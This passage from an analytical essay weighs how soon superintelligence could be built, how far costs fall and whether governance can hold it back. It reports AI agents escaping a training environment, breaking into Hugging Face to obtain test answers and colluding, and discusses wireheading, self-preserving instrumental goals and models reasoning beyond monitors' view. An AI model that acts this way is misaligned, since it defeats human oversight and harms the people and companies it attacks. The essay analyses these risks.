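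Sutskever calls 2012 to 2020 an age of research and 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling. Companies could safely invest in pre-training because larger networks with more data and computing power reliably gave better results. He doubts that another hundredfold increase would transform everything. He thinks human learning points to some "machine learning principle", but he will not share his opinions about it in public. Nobody else can check a secret principle, and Sutskever has an interest in the outcome, since his company has raised $3 billion to do research different from its rivals'. He also concedes that neurons may do more computation than people think, in which case hardware would explain part of the gap between human and machine learning.

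If an idea is missing, finding it might not take much computing power. Sutskever points out that the inventors of the transformer, the design behind today's language models, used no more than 64 chips in any one experiment. A small group could therefore find the next such idea, though the transformer became famous only after people tested it at much larger scales.

Richard Sutton, who won the 2024 Turing Award for his work on reinforcement learning, has a more specific complaint, which is that language models cannot learn on the job. He does not oppose scale, and his best-known essay, *The Bitter Lesson*, argues that general methods that use growing computing power beat methods that build in human knowledge. After interviewing him in September 2025, Patel summed up his position in *Richard Sutton*: however much developers scale these models, they will need a new architecture that learns continually,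 and such a system would not need a separate training phase. In a lecture covered in NUS News' *Experience beats knowledge*, Sutton predicted that people would come to see language models as a "momentary fixation". He added that most reinforcement learning algorithms can't learn continually either.

Sutton is right that companies usually stop updating a model's weights before they release it. A model can still keep written notes, and its developers can train a successor every few months, but it is unclear whether these are good enough substitutes for continuing to update the weights. The models' failure to meet Epoch's staff standard fits his diagnosis, though it could have other causes.

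Sutton and Sutskever gave these interviews before the mathematical proofs of 2026. LeCun spoke later, and he accepts that language models excel at mathematics and programming, which he says involve predictable sequences. That description fits the proof of the Riemann hypothesis poorly. Known methods have clearly achieved a lot where a computer can check the answers. The critics have a better case about learning from a few examples or from experience at work, because nobody has yet demonstrated a method that learns as well as people do in these ways. Genewein and colleagues write that progress might continue without major obstacles until at least the end of the decade, or that the current approach might reach its limits by then.

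The critics disagree with Altman about how much remains to be discovered, but agree that people can discover it. Sutskever says that the way people learn is proof that "it can be done", and both he and LeCun have founded companies to find what is missing. Their objections are reasons to expect superintelligence later, and are compatible with Bengio's view that people will eventually know the recipe.

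### What experts forecast

The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys a panel of AI experts and superforecasters. The panel has 339 experts, according to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), a paper about the project. Most of the superforecasters qualified by finishing in the top 2 per cent for accuracy in one year of a forecasting tournament run by a US intelligence research agency.

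The survey of April and May 2026 asked about AGI, which the institute defined strictly as a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90 per cent of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. Running it may cost no more than five times as much as human labour. Panellists gave the probability that more than half of the panel will agree before 2100 that such a system exists, and the year in which they would expect this if it happens.

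In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert gives an 80 per cent probability that AGI will arrive this century and, assuming it does, a date of 2050. The median superforecaster gives the same probability and a date of 2047. Both dates are earlier than they would be without that assumption. Multiplying the experts' probabilities of AGI by given dates by 0.8 gives a rough overall forecast.

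| By the year | Chance, assuming AGI arrives before 2100 | Approximate overall chance |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |
| 2100 | 100% | 80% |

The overall chance doesn't reach one half until the late 2050s. The last column is approximate because it combines the medians of two separate answers, and the expert who gave the median probability may not have given the median date.

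These figures are not forecasts of when people will know the principles. A company could have a working recipe years before it sells a system that is cheap enough and good enough at every desk job to meet the definition. The remaining 20 per cent covers wars, bans and high costs as well as the possibility that nobody finds the right ideas. A system could also meet the definition without being superintelligent, since it would only have to outperform nine professionals in ten, not all of them. We also can't tell from the dates which side of the dispute the experts are on, because someone who answers 2050 might expect either slow progress with known methods or a new idea in the 2040s.

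The panel's short-term forecasts already look too cautious. The panel also predicted the length of the longest software tasks that AI agents would complete with 80 per cent reliability by the end of 2026. The figure was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April, and the median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by December. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR published a result of 3 hours 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. This is only a modest reason to expect AGI earlier than the panel does, because people can misjudge a year of progress in software and still be right about how long it will take to automate every desk job.

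## From known principles to a finished system

If researchers learned the principles of superintelligence tomorrow, somebody would still have to decide to build it, find the money, chips and electricity, and spend months or years on the work. Bengio's phrase "as soon as" leaves out these steps. The time between understanding a principle and putting it to use can vary widely. Physicists built an atomic bomb less than seven years after the discovery of fission, but they are still working on practical fusion power, even though they have understood fusion for decades.

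### Fission and fusion

In December 1938, the German chemists Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann bombarded uranium with neutrons and found that this produced barium, an element a little over half as heavy. Within weeks, Lise Meitner and Otto Frisch explained that uranium nuclei were splitting, a process they called fission. Other physicists soon found that each split releases more neutrons, which can split more nuclei in a chain reaction. The United States tested the first nuclear bomb on 16 July 1945, six years and seven months after the discovery.

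Most of the effort in between went into making the explosive material. Less than 1 per cent of natural uranium is uranium-235, the form that a uranium bomb needs, and separating it from the rest took some of the largest factories in the world. The project cost about $2 billion at the prices of the time, and roughly nine-tenths of that went on building factories and producing uranium-235 and plutonium. Designing a bomb is easier. In the 1960s, the weapons laboratory at Livermore in California asked a few young physicists with no weapons experience to design one from public information, and within about three years they had a credible design. Yet only nine countries have nuclear weapons today, partly because the material is still hard to make.

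Fusion, in which light nuclei join and release energy, has gone very differently. Physicists fused hydrogen nuclei in a laboratory in 1934, and by 1939 Hans Bethe had explained how fusion powers the stars. In the 1950s, the British engineer John Lawson worked out what a power plant would have to achieve. For the easiest fuel, a mixture of two heavy forms of hydrogen, the condition is roughly

n × T × τ ≥ 3 × 10²¹,

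where n is the number of nuclei per cubic metre, T is the temperature in units of about 12 million degrees, and τ is the number of seconds for which the fuel holds its heat. With 10²⁰ nuclei per cubic metre at about 170 million degrees, the fuel has to hold its heat for two seconds. Seventy years later, nobody has a commercial fusion power plant. In December 2022, scientists at the National Ignition Facility in California got 3.15 megajoules out of fuel that their lasers had hit with 2.05, but the lasers had drawn about 300 megajoules from the grid.

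The main problem with fission was producing enough fissile material, and money could solve it. The American government did not know which production method would work best, so it paid for several at once. Once enough of the material is in one place, the chain reaction proceeds by itself at room temperature. Fusion fuel, by contrast, has to be hotter than the centre of the sun, and it keeps escaping confinement. As physicists built larger machines, each of which took years, they met kinds of turbulence they had not expected. The governments behind ITER, the largest fusion experiment, signed their agreement in 2006 and hoped to switch it on in 2016. They now expect research to begin in 2034.

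The two projects also had different motives. The Americans feared that Germany would get the bomb first, so they were willing to pay almost anything. A fusion plant would sell electricity, which people can already get from coal, gas, wind and sunlight.

However, physicists released fusion energy in a bomb within two years of finding a workable design. In early 1951, Edward Teller and Stanislaw Ulam worked out how to ignite fusion fuel with a fission bomb, and the United States tested a hydrogen bomb in November 1952. The bomb was easier to build than a power plant because it had to work only once and nobody had to contain the explosion.

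### Which of them AI resembles

In its materials, AI is more like fission after the factories were running. The chips are expensive, but manufacturers already produce them by the million, and a company that wants more computing power can buy it. The time that a training run takes is easy to estimate:

time = operations needed / (number of chips × speed of each chip × share of that speed in use).

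A modern AI chip can perform about 10^15 operations per second. If training used 40 per cent of this capacity, 100,000 chips would complete a run of 10^26 operations in 29 days. If the known method required 10^29 operations, the same chips would need 79 years, so developers would have to wait for more chips or better algorithms. If available computing power grew 2.5-fold a year and algorithms became six times as efficient each year, this thousandfold gap would close in about two and a half years.

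The motive is also strong, and AI companies have an advantage over both nuclear projects because they can sell unfinished versions. A fusion reactor that produces half the energy it uses is worthless to customers, but they will pay for a language model that does half of a programmer's job, and that income helps to fund the next model. Developers can also test an idea on a small model within days or weeks, whereas fusion researchers may wait a decade for their next machine.

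AI could still turn out like fusion in its engineering. Lawson knew what a reactor had to achieve but not how to achieve it, and people who know the principles of superintelligence only as a theory could be in the same position. If they have a working recipe, they have already overcome most of the unexpected obstacles and mainly need to buy chips and run the training. "As soon as" is then a forgivable exaggeration for a delay of months or years.

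The hydrogen bomb is a more worrying precedent, because Claim 3 is about a potentially rogue AI, which nobody has to control. If alignment is as hard as Bengio fears, people might be able to build an uncontrolled superintelligence decades before a controlled one, just as they built the hydrogen bomb long before any fusion power plant. The comparison is imperfect, because an army can use an explosion, whereas companies can't sell a system that ignores its customers and so have a commercial reason to make their systems obedient, at least when customers can see what the systems do.

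### Falling costs and more builders

In his FAQ, Bengio contrasts AI with nuclear weapons. Nuclear material is hard to obtain and few people can operate the weapons, whereas anybody can download software that its developers have put online. This is true of finished programs, but training a leading model still costs a great deal. The number of people who could build superintelligence from known principles depends on how quickly that cost falls.

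Better algorithms let developers get the same result with fewer operations. Ho and colleagues (2025) estimated in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* that algorithms become about six times as efficient each year. Jared Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that such gains have been the main source of recent growth in what models can do. Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10^26 operations each, including some that were ahead of every earlier model. Outsiders had usually guessed that the training took more operations than it did.

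The supply of computing power is growing too. Epoch AI (2026) estimates in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* that the total power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. It also estimates that the world's capacity to run AI agents rose 4.6-fold in the year to mid-2026, largely because of newer chips. Builders need this capacity to run a system after training it, and a builder who can run a thousand copies has far more power than one who can run only one.

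To see what a sixfold annual improvement means, suppose that somebody trains the first superintelligent system with 10^26 operations. At the speed assumed above, that takes about 69 million hours of work by a single chip. If renting a chip costs $2 an hour, the bill is about $140 million. After t years of better algorithms, the cost of training an equally capable system is

$140 million / 6^t.

The cost would fall to $23 million after one year, $3.9 million after two and $650,000 after three. If only a large company or a government could afford the system at first, a midsize company could afford it about two years later, and a wealthy individual not long after that. These figures depend on algorithms improving sixfold a year. If they improved threefold instead, the cost would take more than three years to fall to $3.9 million. Cheaper chips would shorten the time in either case.

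### Why the frontier may stay expensive

These figures are for matching a system that already exists. The cost of building the best system may not fall, because companies can spend what they save on something more ambitious. A phone now outperforms the Cray-1, a supercomputer that cost about $8 million in 1976, but the fastest supercomputer of 2022 cost about $600 million. If superintelligence requires a much larger training run than today's models, the first one could cost billions even as matching last year's models gets cheaper.

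The final training run is also only part of the expense. Kaplan calls computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, and companies use large amounts of it to run experiments, produce artificial training data and do reinforcement learning. A company that already knows the method can skip the failed experiments that the first builder had to pay for, so the gap between their costs is even larger than the sixfold rate implies.

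But small builders may not get the full benefit of better algorithms. Tom Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, explains that many improvements help little in small training runs and more in large ones. In his hypothetical example, a new design saves only about a tenth on a run of 10^20 operations but makes a run of 10^25 four times as efficient. A builder with few chips would then fall further behind than the average rate of improvement suggests. The best algorithms may also be secret, and outsiders would then have to steal or rediscover them before their own costs fall.

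Kaplan expects the final run to matter less in future. He thinks that as AI makes researchers more productive, a company might be able to stay at the frontier without ever using more than 10^26 operations in one run, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese technology outlet's detailed account of his article. He is an interested party, but the models Anthropic has already released make his prediction credible.

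If he is right, governments have been using the wrong measure. Laws in California and New York apply their strictest safety rules to developers at a threshold of 10^26 operations. Anthropic's Sam McCandlish says that a threshold like this can miss very capable models, and that the Hugging Face break-in fell outside the rules because of it. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports that since June the company has recommended lowering the threshold to 10^25. If efficiency improves sixfold a year, this tenfold reduction would offset about 15 months of progress, after which developers could do with 10^25 operations what had taken 10^26.

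Plans for international agreements have a similar weakness. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a short pseudonymous post on the forum LessWrong, points out that one such plan would let researchers publish better algorithms because it assumes inspectors would be watching every cluster of chips large enough to use them. If dangerous systems need only modest clusters, inspectors would have far more places to watch. Another user, Vladimir Nesov, replied that Anthropic's statement covers only "most" of its models, so its strongest could have used more than 10^26 operations. That is a fair correction to the present figures, but it would only postpone the difficulty.

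### Whether somebody will always build it

Bostrom's technological completion conjecture supports the inference that once many people can afford to build something, one of them will. In his book *Superintelligence*, he limits the conjecture to important basic capabilities, which answers the objection about Niagara Falls. The only exception is if science and technology as a whole stop developing, so a ban on a single technology would not count. The conjecture therefore implies that people who kept doing science but tried to avoid superintelligence would eventually get it.

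Chalmers leaves more room for people to decide against building superintelligence. He lists three kinds of defeater: disasters, such as a nuclear war that destroys the chip factories; disinclination, where everyone able to build superintelligence decides against it; and active prevention, such as a government stopping those who want to go ahead. He reasons that people who can do something will do it if they are motivated enough and their circumstances are reasonably favourable, so a defeater has to affect either the motive or the circumstances. He avoids defining a defeater as anything that would prevent superintelligence, since his conclusion would then be true by definition.

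Chalmers notes that a shortage of resources could count as an unfavourable circumstance or as a sign that the capacity was never there. He says the distinction matters little for his argument, but it matters for Claim 3. A student who has the recipe but no money can't build a superintelligent system in any useful sense of "can", while a rich company with the same recipe can, even if a law forbids it. Claim 3 is best read as being about the best-placed builder, so a worldwide lack of chips would make it false but a worldwide ban would not.

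Disinclination has to be unanimous, which becomes less likely as costs fall. Suppose that each organisation able to build the system has a 90 per cent chance of deciding not to, and that they decide independently. If there are n of them, the chance that all decline is

0.9ⁿ.

If each organisation independently has a 90 per cent chance of holding back, the chance that they all do is 59 per cent with five organisations and about 0.003 per cent with 100. Assuming independence is too pessimistic, because organisations that share a law or a professional taboo tend to make the same choice. But the calculation shows why people who want to rely on restraint care so much about the number of builders.

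### Technologies that people held back

The conjecture has no deadline, so no delay can refute it, but a long enough delay might be sufficient in practice. Human reproductive cloning is one of the best examples of such a delay. Scottish scientists announced in February 1997 that they had cloned a sheep, Dolly, from an adult cell. In 2018, Chinese scientists announced the birth of two macaques cloned with a refined version of the same technique. A determined clinic could probably attempt this with humans, but nobody is known to have cloned a person in the nearly 30 years since Dolly was announced. Many countries ban it, and most scientists find the idea repugnant.

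Human cloning was also an easy technology to give up. The success rate in animals is low, and failures include miscarriages and deformities. Few people want a cloned child when there are other ways to have a child, and a country without human clones doesn't fall behind its rivals. Because countries gave up so little, their restraint is weak evidence that they would forgo a technology that might be worth trillions of dollars.

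Scientists were less successful at preventing the birth of gene-edited babies. Most agreed that it was far too early to try, but in November 2018 the Chinese biophysicist He Jiankui announced that he had edited the embryos of twin girls. He had needed only a small team and equipment found in many laboratories, and the world learned about it largely because he wanted the credit. A Chinese court later sent him to prison, which may have discouraged others, but the babies had already been born.

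Biological weapons are a closer parallel to AI, because states thought these weapons might give them an advantage. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 convention that banned them and then secretly expanded its programme until it employed tens of thousands of people. Other governments could not prove this for years, because the convention had no inspectors and a factory for making germ weapons can look much like one for making vaccines. A treaty on AI would need a better way to detect violations.

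The usual reply to examples like cloning is that AI is more profitable and easier to hide. The point about profit is correct. AI Impacts estimates that superhuman AI would be worth at least as much as the global labour market, and cloning never promised profits on that scale. But profit also depends on what the law allows. A company can't openly sell a product that would put its directors in prison, and its investors would presumably lose interest. A government would be more tempted than a company, since it can exempt itself from its own laws.

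How easy AI is to hide depends on its scale. An enormous data centre shows up in satellite pictures and electricity company records. A cluster of 10,000 chips is much less conspicuous, and by the earlier arithmetic it could complete a run of 10^26 operations in under ten months. What happens inside a known data centre is even harder to see. 机器之心 reports that Anthropic had an unreleased model in August 2026 that predicted text almost as well as Fable 5.2, the strongest model it had released by December. Outsiders learned how good the August model was only when Kaplan published the figures in December. A finished model, unlike a bomb, is also a computer file, so a thief who copies it gets the result of the whole training run without paying for it.

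So AI is harder to hold back than cloning, and it may become harder to hold back than nuclear weapons as AI gets cheaper to build. Restraint is easier now than it may be later because only a few companies have the best algorithms and the most chips.

### OpenAI's proposal

In 2023 Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, who then ran OpenAI, wrote in the post *Governance of superintelligence* that it would be very difficult to stop people from creating superintelligence. They argued that the cost of building it falls every year and the number of builders keeps growing, so stopping them would take something like global surveillance, which might fail anyway.

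By November 2026, Altman and Brockman were proposing to limit how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, they still call it imperative to keep building smarter AI. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports the two principles behind the proposal. The limits can loosen as safety methods improve and people become more capable, and a company should have to show that it has enough safeguards before it passes each one. Altman and Brockman say they would rather never build superintelligence than lose control of the future to it. They do not say where the first limit should be, who would check that companies respect it, or what would happen to a company that did not.

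They suggest measuring progress by perplexity, an idea that their chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had proposed a week earlier. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. If the model gave the words that actually came next the probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on up to p_N, its perplexity is

(p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N)^(−1/N).

For example, a model that gave one word a probability of 1/2 and the next a probability of 1/8 has a perplexity of 4 over those two words, as though it had been choosing among four equally likely words each time. Lower perplexity is better, and researchers usually quote its logarithm, which they call the loss. Developers can measure it after the first stage of training, before reinforcement learning has taught the model to act. Pachocki published OpenAI's figures, although this helps its competitors. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026)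 quotes a member of METR's staff who was unsure that perplexity is the right measure but thought it much better than counting computing power alone.

The proposal assumes that the leading companies can stop at a line if they all agree to, and that nobody else will cross it while they wait. The second assumption holds only for a limited time. If algorithms improve sixfold a year and everyone has access to them, a builder with a thirty-sixth of the leaders' computing power reaches the line two years after they do. An agreement among a few companies can therefore delay the crossing, but it can't prevent it indefinitely unless it also covers the followers or keeps the algorithms from them.

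OpenAI has at least shown that a company can stop for a while. It says that in September, after an agent escaped from its closed training environment, it paused training and testing of its most capable models "at a real competitive cost". Altman and Brockman use that disadvantage to argue for shared rules, since a company that stops alone may be overtaken.

### Kaplan's answer

Kaplan praised Pachocki for publishing the data, released Anthropic's own data and offered to work on shared measures. He agrees that people must not let AI improve itself without human oversight. But he thinks a limit on loss would have three drawbacks, which 机器之心 describes in detail.

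The loss doesn't measure what a model gains from reinforcement learning. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a loss of 0.876, better than the 0.902 of its reasoning model o3, yet o3 scored 149 on Anthropic's index of general ability and GPT-4.5 only 137. A limit set between the two losses would have blocked the weaker model and allowed the stronger one. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet all had a loss of about 0.279, while their scores on the index rose from 130 to 140.5. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) cautions that Anthropic did not test all the models under the same conditions, but that is unlikely to explain why o3 scored 12 points higher despite its worse loss.

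Companies could also easily make the loss look worse, for instance by changing how they finish the first stage of training. Customers do not pay for a low loss, so nobody would complain. But a company could lower its score on an index of ability only by making its product worse or lying about it.

Kaplan's last objection is that a cap on the first stage of training would push companies to train smaller models much harder by reinforcement learning, which could be more dangerous. One badly designed reward among thousands can teach a model to cheat. Of four recent Claude models that went through the same later training, the larger ones behaved better in Anthropic's automated audits, with misbehaviour scores falling from 3.19 for the smallest to 2.67 for the largest. This is weak evidence, because the largest model was also the best at noticing that it was being tested and may have behaved well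 for that reason. OpenAI has the opposite worry, that models with a lower loss can do more of their reasoning without writing it down, where people can't monitor it. Kaplan agrees that this happens but replies that the models used as monitors will improve too.

He would keep the loss as an early warning and add tests of general ability, whether a model can evade monitoring, and how much of the research AI does by itself. Outside evaluators working inside each company would check the results. His first objection seems decisive against using the loss alone. His list is harder to game, but it is also harder to turn into a single threshold that everyone can see a company cross.

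### Slowing down and stopping

In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower progress in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He wants companies to admit outside evaluators, democratic governments to coordinate limits on the rate of progress, and the United States to seek an understanding with China. He thinks a pause in 2023 would have achieved little, because researchers could not have learned much about controlling stronger models from the weak ones they had then. He believes they can learn much more from today's models, so even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger.

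But *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". Amodei argues that authoritarian states must not build advanced AI first, that its benefits are great and that people can build it safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. The company has put off the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to protect the model from theft and improve its alignment. *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (Landymore, 2026) reports that Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones. These delays are small given that the length of the tasks agents can finish doubles every 3.6 months.

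Amodei's position is weaker than it looks. To slow AI down worldwide, governments would have to monitor one another's data centres, and if they could do that well enough to enforce a slowdown, they could probably enforce a halt too. He can argue that a slowdown would restrict countries less, so they would be more willing to sign an agreement and less tempted to break it. That would make a halt harder to agree on, but not infeasible to enforce.

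Others want to stop development. The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* (2025), which Bengio and Hinton signed, calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely, and strong public support. MIRI thinks that a sufficiently aggressive policy could still avert catastrophe. Its researchers have proposed an international agreement that would restrict research into better algorithms as well as the size of training runs. Restricting research answers the objection that falling costs would defeat any limit on chips, but it has a serious drawback. Governments would have to police what people may discover and publish, which is harder to monitor than chips.

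Supporters of a ban assume governments can stop every capable builder, including one another. Amodei assumes governments can slow the builders down but not stop them. OpenAI's leaders assume a few companies can halt at agreed points. None of them denies that somebody could build a superintelligent system. They disagree about how many people will be able to, how soon, and whether all of them can be persuaded or forced to wait.

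## From a system that could be built to a catastrophe

Claims 2 and 3 are about a system that "could behave" in catastrophically harmful ways, but knowing that a system could cause harm isn't enough to work out how likely it is to do so. An airline pilot could crash a plane into a city, but people board planes without much worry because hardly any pilot wants to, airlines check their pilots' health, and a second pilot sits in the cockpit.

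Claim 2 also defines "potentially rogue" broadly, to include every superintelligent agent whose goals do not guarantee that it will avoid harming humanity. Engineers can rarely guarantee anything about complicated software, so nearly every superintelligent agent would qualify, even one that never did any harm. Predicting a catastrophe requires the further assumptions that somebody will build the system, that it will act on a harmful goal, that it will have the means to do great damage, and that nobody will stop it in time.

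Bengio accepts that harm may not follow, but he uses companies to illustrate how power could magnify a slight misalignment. Society wants companies to provide useful things without doing harm, but that is hard to measure, so it tells them to maximise profit within the law. Some pollute because the fine is smaller than the profit, and the most powerful companies lobby for laws that suit them. In the FAQ, Bengio adds that people differ much less in intelligence than in power, so many weak people can unite against a strong one. They might not manage this against a machine far more intelligent than any of them.

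The comparison only partly supports him. Companies have done great harm, but governments have fined them and broken them up, and most people are better off because companies exist. The main difference, as Bengio points out, is that an AI system could act without human employees. Employees sometimes refuse orders or report their employers to the police.

### How a rogue system could arise

In Bengio's simplest scenario, someone builds a rogue AI on purpose. Hatred and psychosis already drive a few people to mass violence, and the damage is limited mainly because such people are rare and lack the means to do more. A public recipe for superintelligence could give them the means. Safeguards might not stop them, since users found ways around ChatGPT's restrictions on racist and violent speech within months of its release. Someone also told an AI agent called Chaos-GPT to destroy humanity, apparently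 as a joke, but the agent was far too weak to do serious harm. A more capable agent could pay criminals who did not know they were working for an AI, so it would not need accomplices who shared its aim.

A rogue AI could also arise by accident. Most goals are usually easier to achieve if the agent keeps running and gets more money and computing power. A system that plans well may therefore pursue these things, which researchers call convergent instrumental goals, without being told to. Bengio imagines a military AI whose task is to destroy an enemy's computer networks. It might seek more data and practice first, and come to treat the enemy's people as obstacles.

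He also worries about wireheading, a term from experiments in which an animal could press a lever to stimulate its own brain and kept pressing until it starved. An AI system trained with rewards might take control of its reward signal, then do whatever was necessary to keep the rewards coming. This is more speculative than his other examples, because a system trained with rewards does not necessarily aim at getting them, just as people do not usually aim at spreading their genes.

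The July break-in at Hugging Face is a real, though much milder, example of a harmful subgoal. InternetUA's Ukrainian news article *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) reports that the agents were trying to find the answers to a cybersecurity test. They attacked another company to get a good score.

In Bengio's last scenario, AI systems become dangerous gradually, without anyone intending murder or making a single bad decision. Thousands of developers make small changes to AI systems, companies and armies keep the versions that perform best, and others copy them. If autonomy and skill at deceiving people improve performance, systems will become more autonomous and deceptive even if nobody intends it. A version that happened to put its own survival first might also spread.

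Selection can also favour safety. People bred dogs from wolves partly by keeping the tame ones, and customers will drop an AI system that deletes their files. But people can select only for what they notice, so competition should remove obvious misbehaviour more reliably than hidden misbehaviour. Selection would also take time, giving regulators a chance to respond. Accidental subgoals worry many researchers more than selection does, because even a careful and well-meaning company could produce them.

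### How much the number of builders matters

Suppose that each organisation able to build superintelligence has a 1 per cent chance of building a rogue system, and that these chances are independent. With n builders, the chance of at least one rogue system is

1 − 0.99ⁿ.

| Number of builders | Chance of at least one rogue system |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1% |
| 5 | 4.9% |
| 100 | 63% |
| 1,000 | 99.996% |

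So a risk that looks tolerable for one company becomes a near certainty if a thousand take it. Limiting access does little until the number of builders is quite small, since going from 1,000 builders to 100 still leaves a 63 per cent chance of catastrophe. Bengio's estimate that cutting access a thousandfold would cut the risk by almost as much is too optimistic here, because going from 1,000 builders to one reduces the chance only about a hundredfold. His estimate would be right if each builder were far less dangerous. If each had a one-in-a-million chance of causing a catastrophe, 1,000 builders would create a risk of 0.1 per cent, and a single builder a thousandth of that.

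As with decisions to hold back, though, the chances are unlikely to be independent, because builders read the same research and may start from the same downloaded model. Suppose they all rely on one safety method, which has a 10 per cent chance of containing a hidden flaw. If it is flawed, each builder has a 10 per cent chance of producing a rogue system, and if it is sound, none of them will. Each builder's overall chance is still 1 per cent, but with 1,000 builders the chance of at least one rogue system falls to about 10 per cent. The bad outcome would be worse, however, because a flawed method would produce about 100 rogue systems, which might help one another. OpenAI's agents were already communicating and collaborating before the attack on Hugging Face, according to *AISN #79* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026).

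The risk could also average 1 per cent but differ greatly between builders. If ten of the 1,000 builders were certain to build a rogue system and the others never would, the average would be the same, but governments could remove all the risk by stopping those ten, provided they could identify them.

### A world with other advanced AI

One rogue system would not necessarily cause a catastrophe. A reader of Bengio's post objected in 2023 that it doesn't account for other people's AI. By the time anyone can build a superhuman rogue AI, the reader argued, others will probably have superhuman or nearly superhuman AI of their own, so the rogue system would have to defeat a humanity aided by those systems.

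*Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) reconstructs a similar argument from LeCun's appearance on Lex Fridman's podcast. In his view, an AI trying to manipulate someone would have to get past that person's own AI assistant, which would be at least as smart and would work like a spam filter. LeCun also expects breakthroughs to spread quickly through the industry, so nobody would keep a decisive lead for long.

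The reader who raised the objection also suggested how Bengio might answer it. Suppose that AI systems with a collective IQ of 200 could destroy the world, but that protecting it takes a collective IQ of 300. The attackers would then have a long head start. IQ is a poor measure of machines, but the example is useful because it allows a simple calculation. Say that the best systems improve by 20 points a year, so there are five years in which someone could destroy the world and nobody could reliably protect it. If malicious builders are two years behind the leaders, the leaders have reached only 240 when the attackers reach 200, and the defence is not ready. If the attackers are six years behind, the leaders have reached 320. In general, the defence is ready in time if

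points gained per year × years the attackers are behind ≥ 100.

LeCun's two points therefore conflict. If breakthroughs spread quickly, nobody gets a lasting advantage, including the defenders. A lead also gives no protection against an accident at the leading company, whose own system would be the first to reach 200. Bengio worries most about a case like this, in which someone finds a better algorithm, scales it up and gets a system far more intelligent than any other. He compares the people in charge of it to people handling dynamite.

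Defenders would also have to make their own AI safe. Bengio agrees that good AI systems could help to fight rogue ones, but points out that people would first need to know how to build them. The philosopher Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, discusses the "alignment tax", the extra money or lost performance involved in making AI safe. If the tax is high, cautious defenders will be at a disadvantage against reckless attackers. But defenders may have enough resources to make up for it. Bengio expects secret rogue projects to have less money and fewer top scientists, and a defender with a hundred times an attacker's resources could spend half of them on safety and still have fifty times as much.

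Whether attack is easier than defence depends on the weapon. Someone who wants to start a pandemic needs one suitable virus, whereas defenders have to detect it, develop a vaccine and get it to billions of people. In computer security, defenders can use AI to find and fix holes in their own software before anyone attacks. That would still be a large change, since current defences, according to Bengio, are designed for one carefully written attack at a time, not many different ones at once. Advanced AI could therefore make the world safer from hackers while leaving it exposed to engineered diseases.

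Caution could weaken the defence as well. If law-abiding companies stop at an agreed limit and a secret project does not, the world's most capable system may be the rogue one. Bengio proposes restricting only systems that nobody has shown to be safe, and having a neutral international organisation build a safe superhuman AI for defence. This would work only if researchers had a reliable way to show that a system is safe.

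The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy doubts that they ever will. He compares permanent control of superintelligence to writing the most complex software ever and keeping it free of bugs for a century or more, in an argument that Koçak and colleagues set beside LeCun's. He adds that extinction would leave no second chance. LeCun replies, in effect, that people have always found countermeasures to new technologies. Yampolskiy's standard is too strict, because a well-defended world could survive many failures as long as each was small. But the history LeCun cites covers only dangers that left people alive to invent countermeasures, so it is weak evidence about a danger that might leave no one alive.

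Claim 3 can be true even if the objection is right, because people could build a potentially rogue AI even in a world that could easily defeat it. But the objection is a serious one to inferring a catastrophe from Claim 3, and the replies to it depend on facts about the future that nobody has established, such as how far behind attackers will be.

### Whether intelligence gives power

Even with no other AI to oppose it, a rogue system might be less powerful than its intelligence suggests. Idle Words' *Superintelligence* (2016), a talk by the web developer Maciej Cegłowski, makes this point with animals. Stephen Hawking was far more intelligent than a cat, but he could neither persuade nor force an unwilling one into its carrier. An AI on a server, with no body, could not use force either. Albert Einstein could have picked the cat up, but his intelligence would hardly have helped him. In the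 1930s, Australian soldiers with machine guns tried to wipe out emus that were troubling farmers, but the birds scattered and survived.

MIRI's *Response to Cegłowski on superintelligence* (2017) answers that an AI with an internet connection would not need a body. It could trade shares, rent computers, make phone calls and pay people to do physical tasks, such as catching the cat. People are also easier to influence than cats, because they respond to arguments, money and blackmail, all of which an AI could deliver through text. On the emus, MIRI argues that repeated contests favour the more intelligent side, as with rats, which people once fought with clubs and cats and now fight with traps, poison and rodent birth control.

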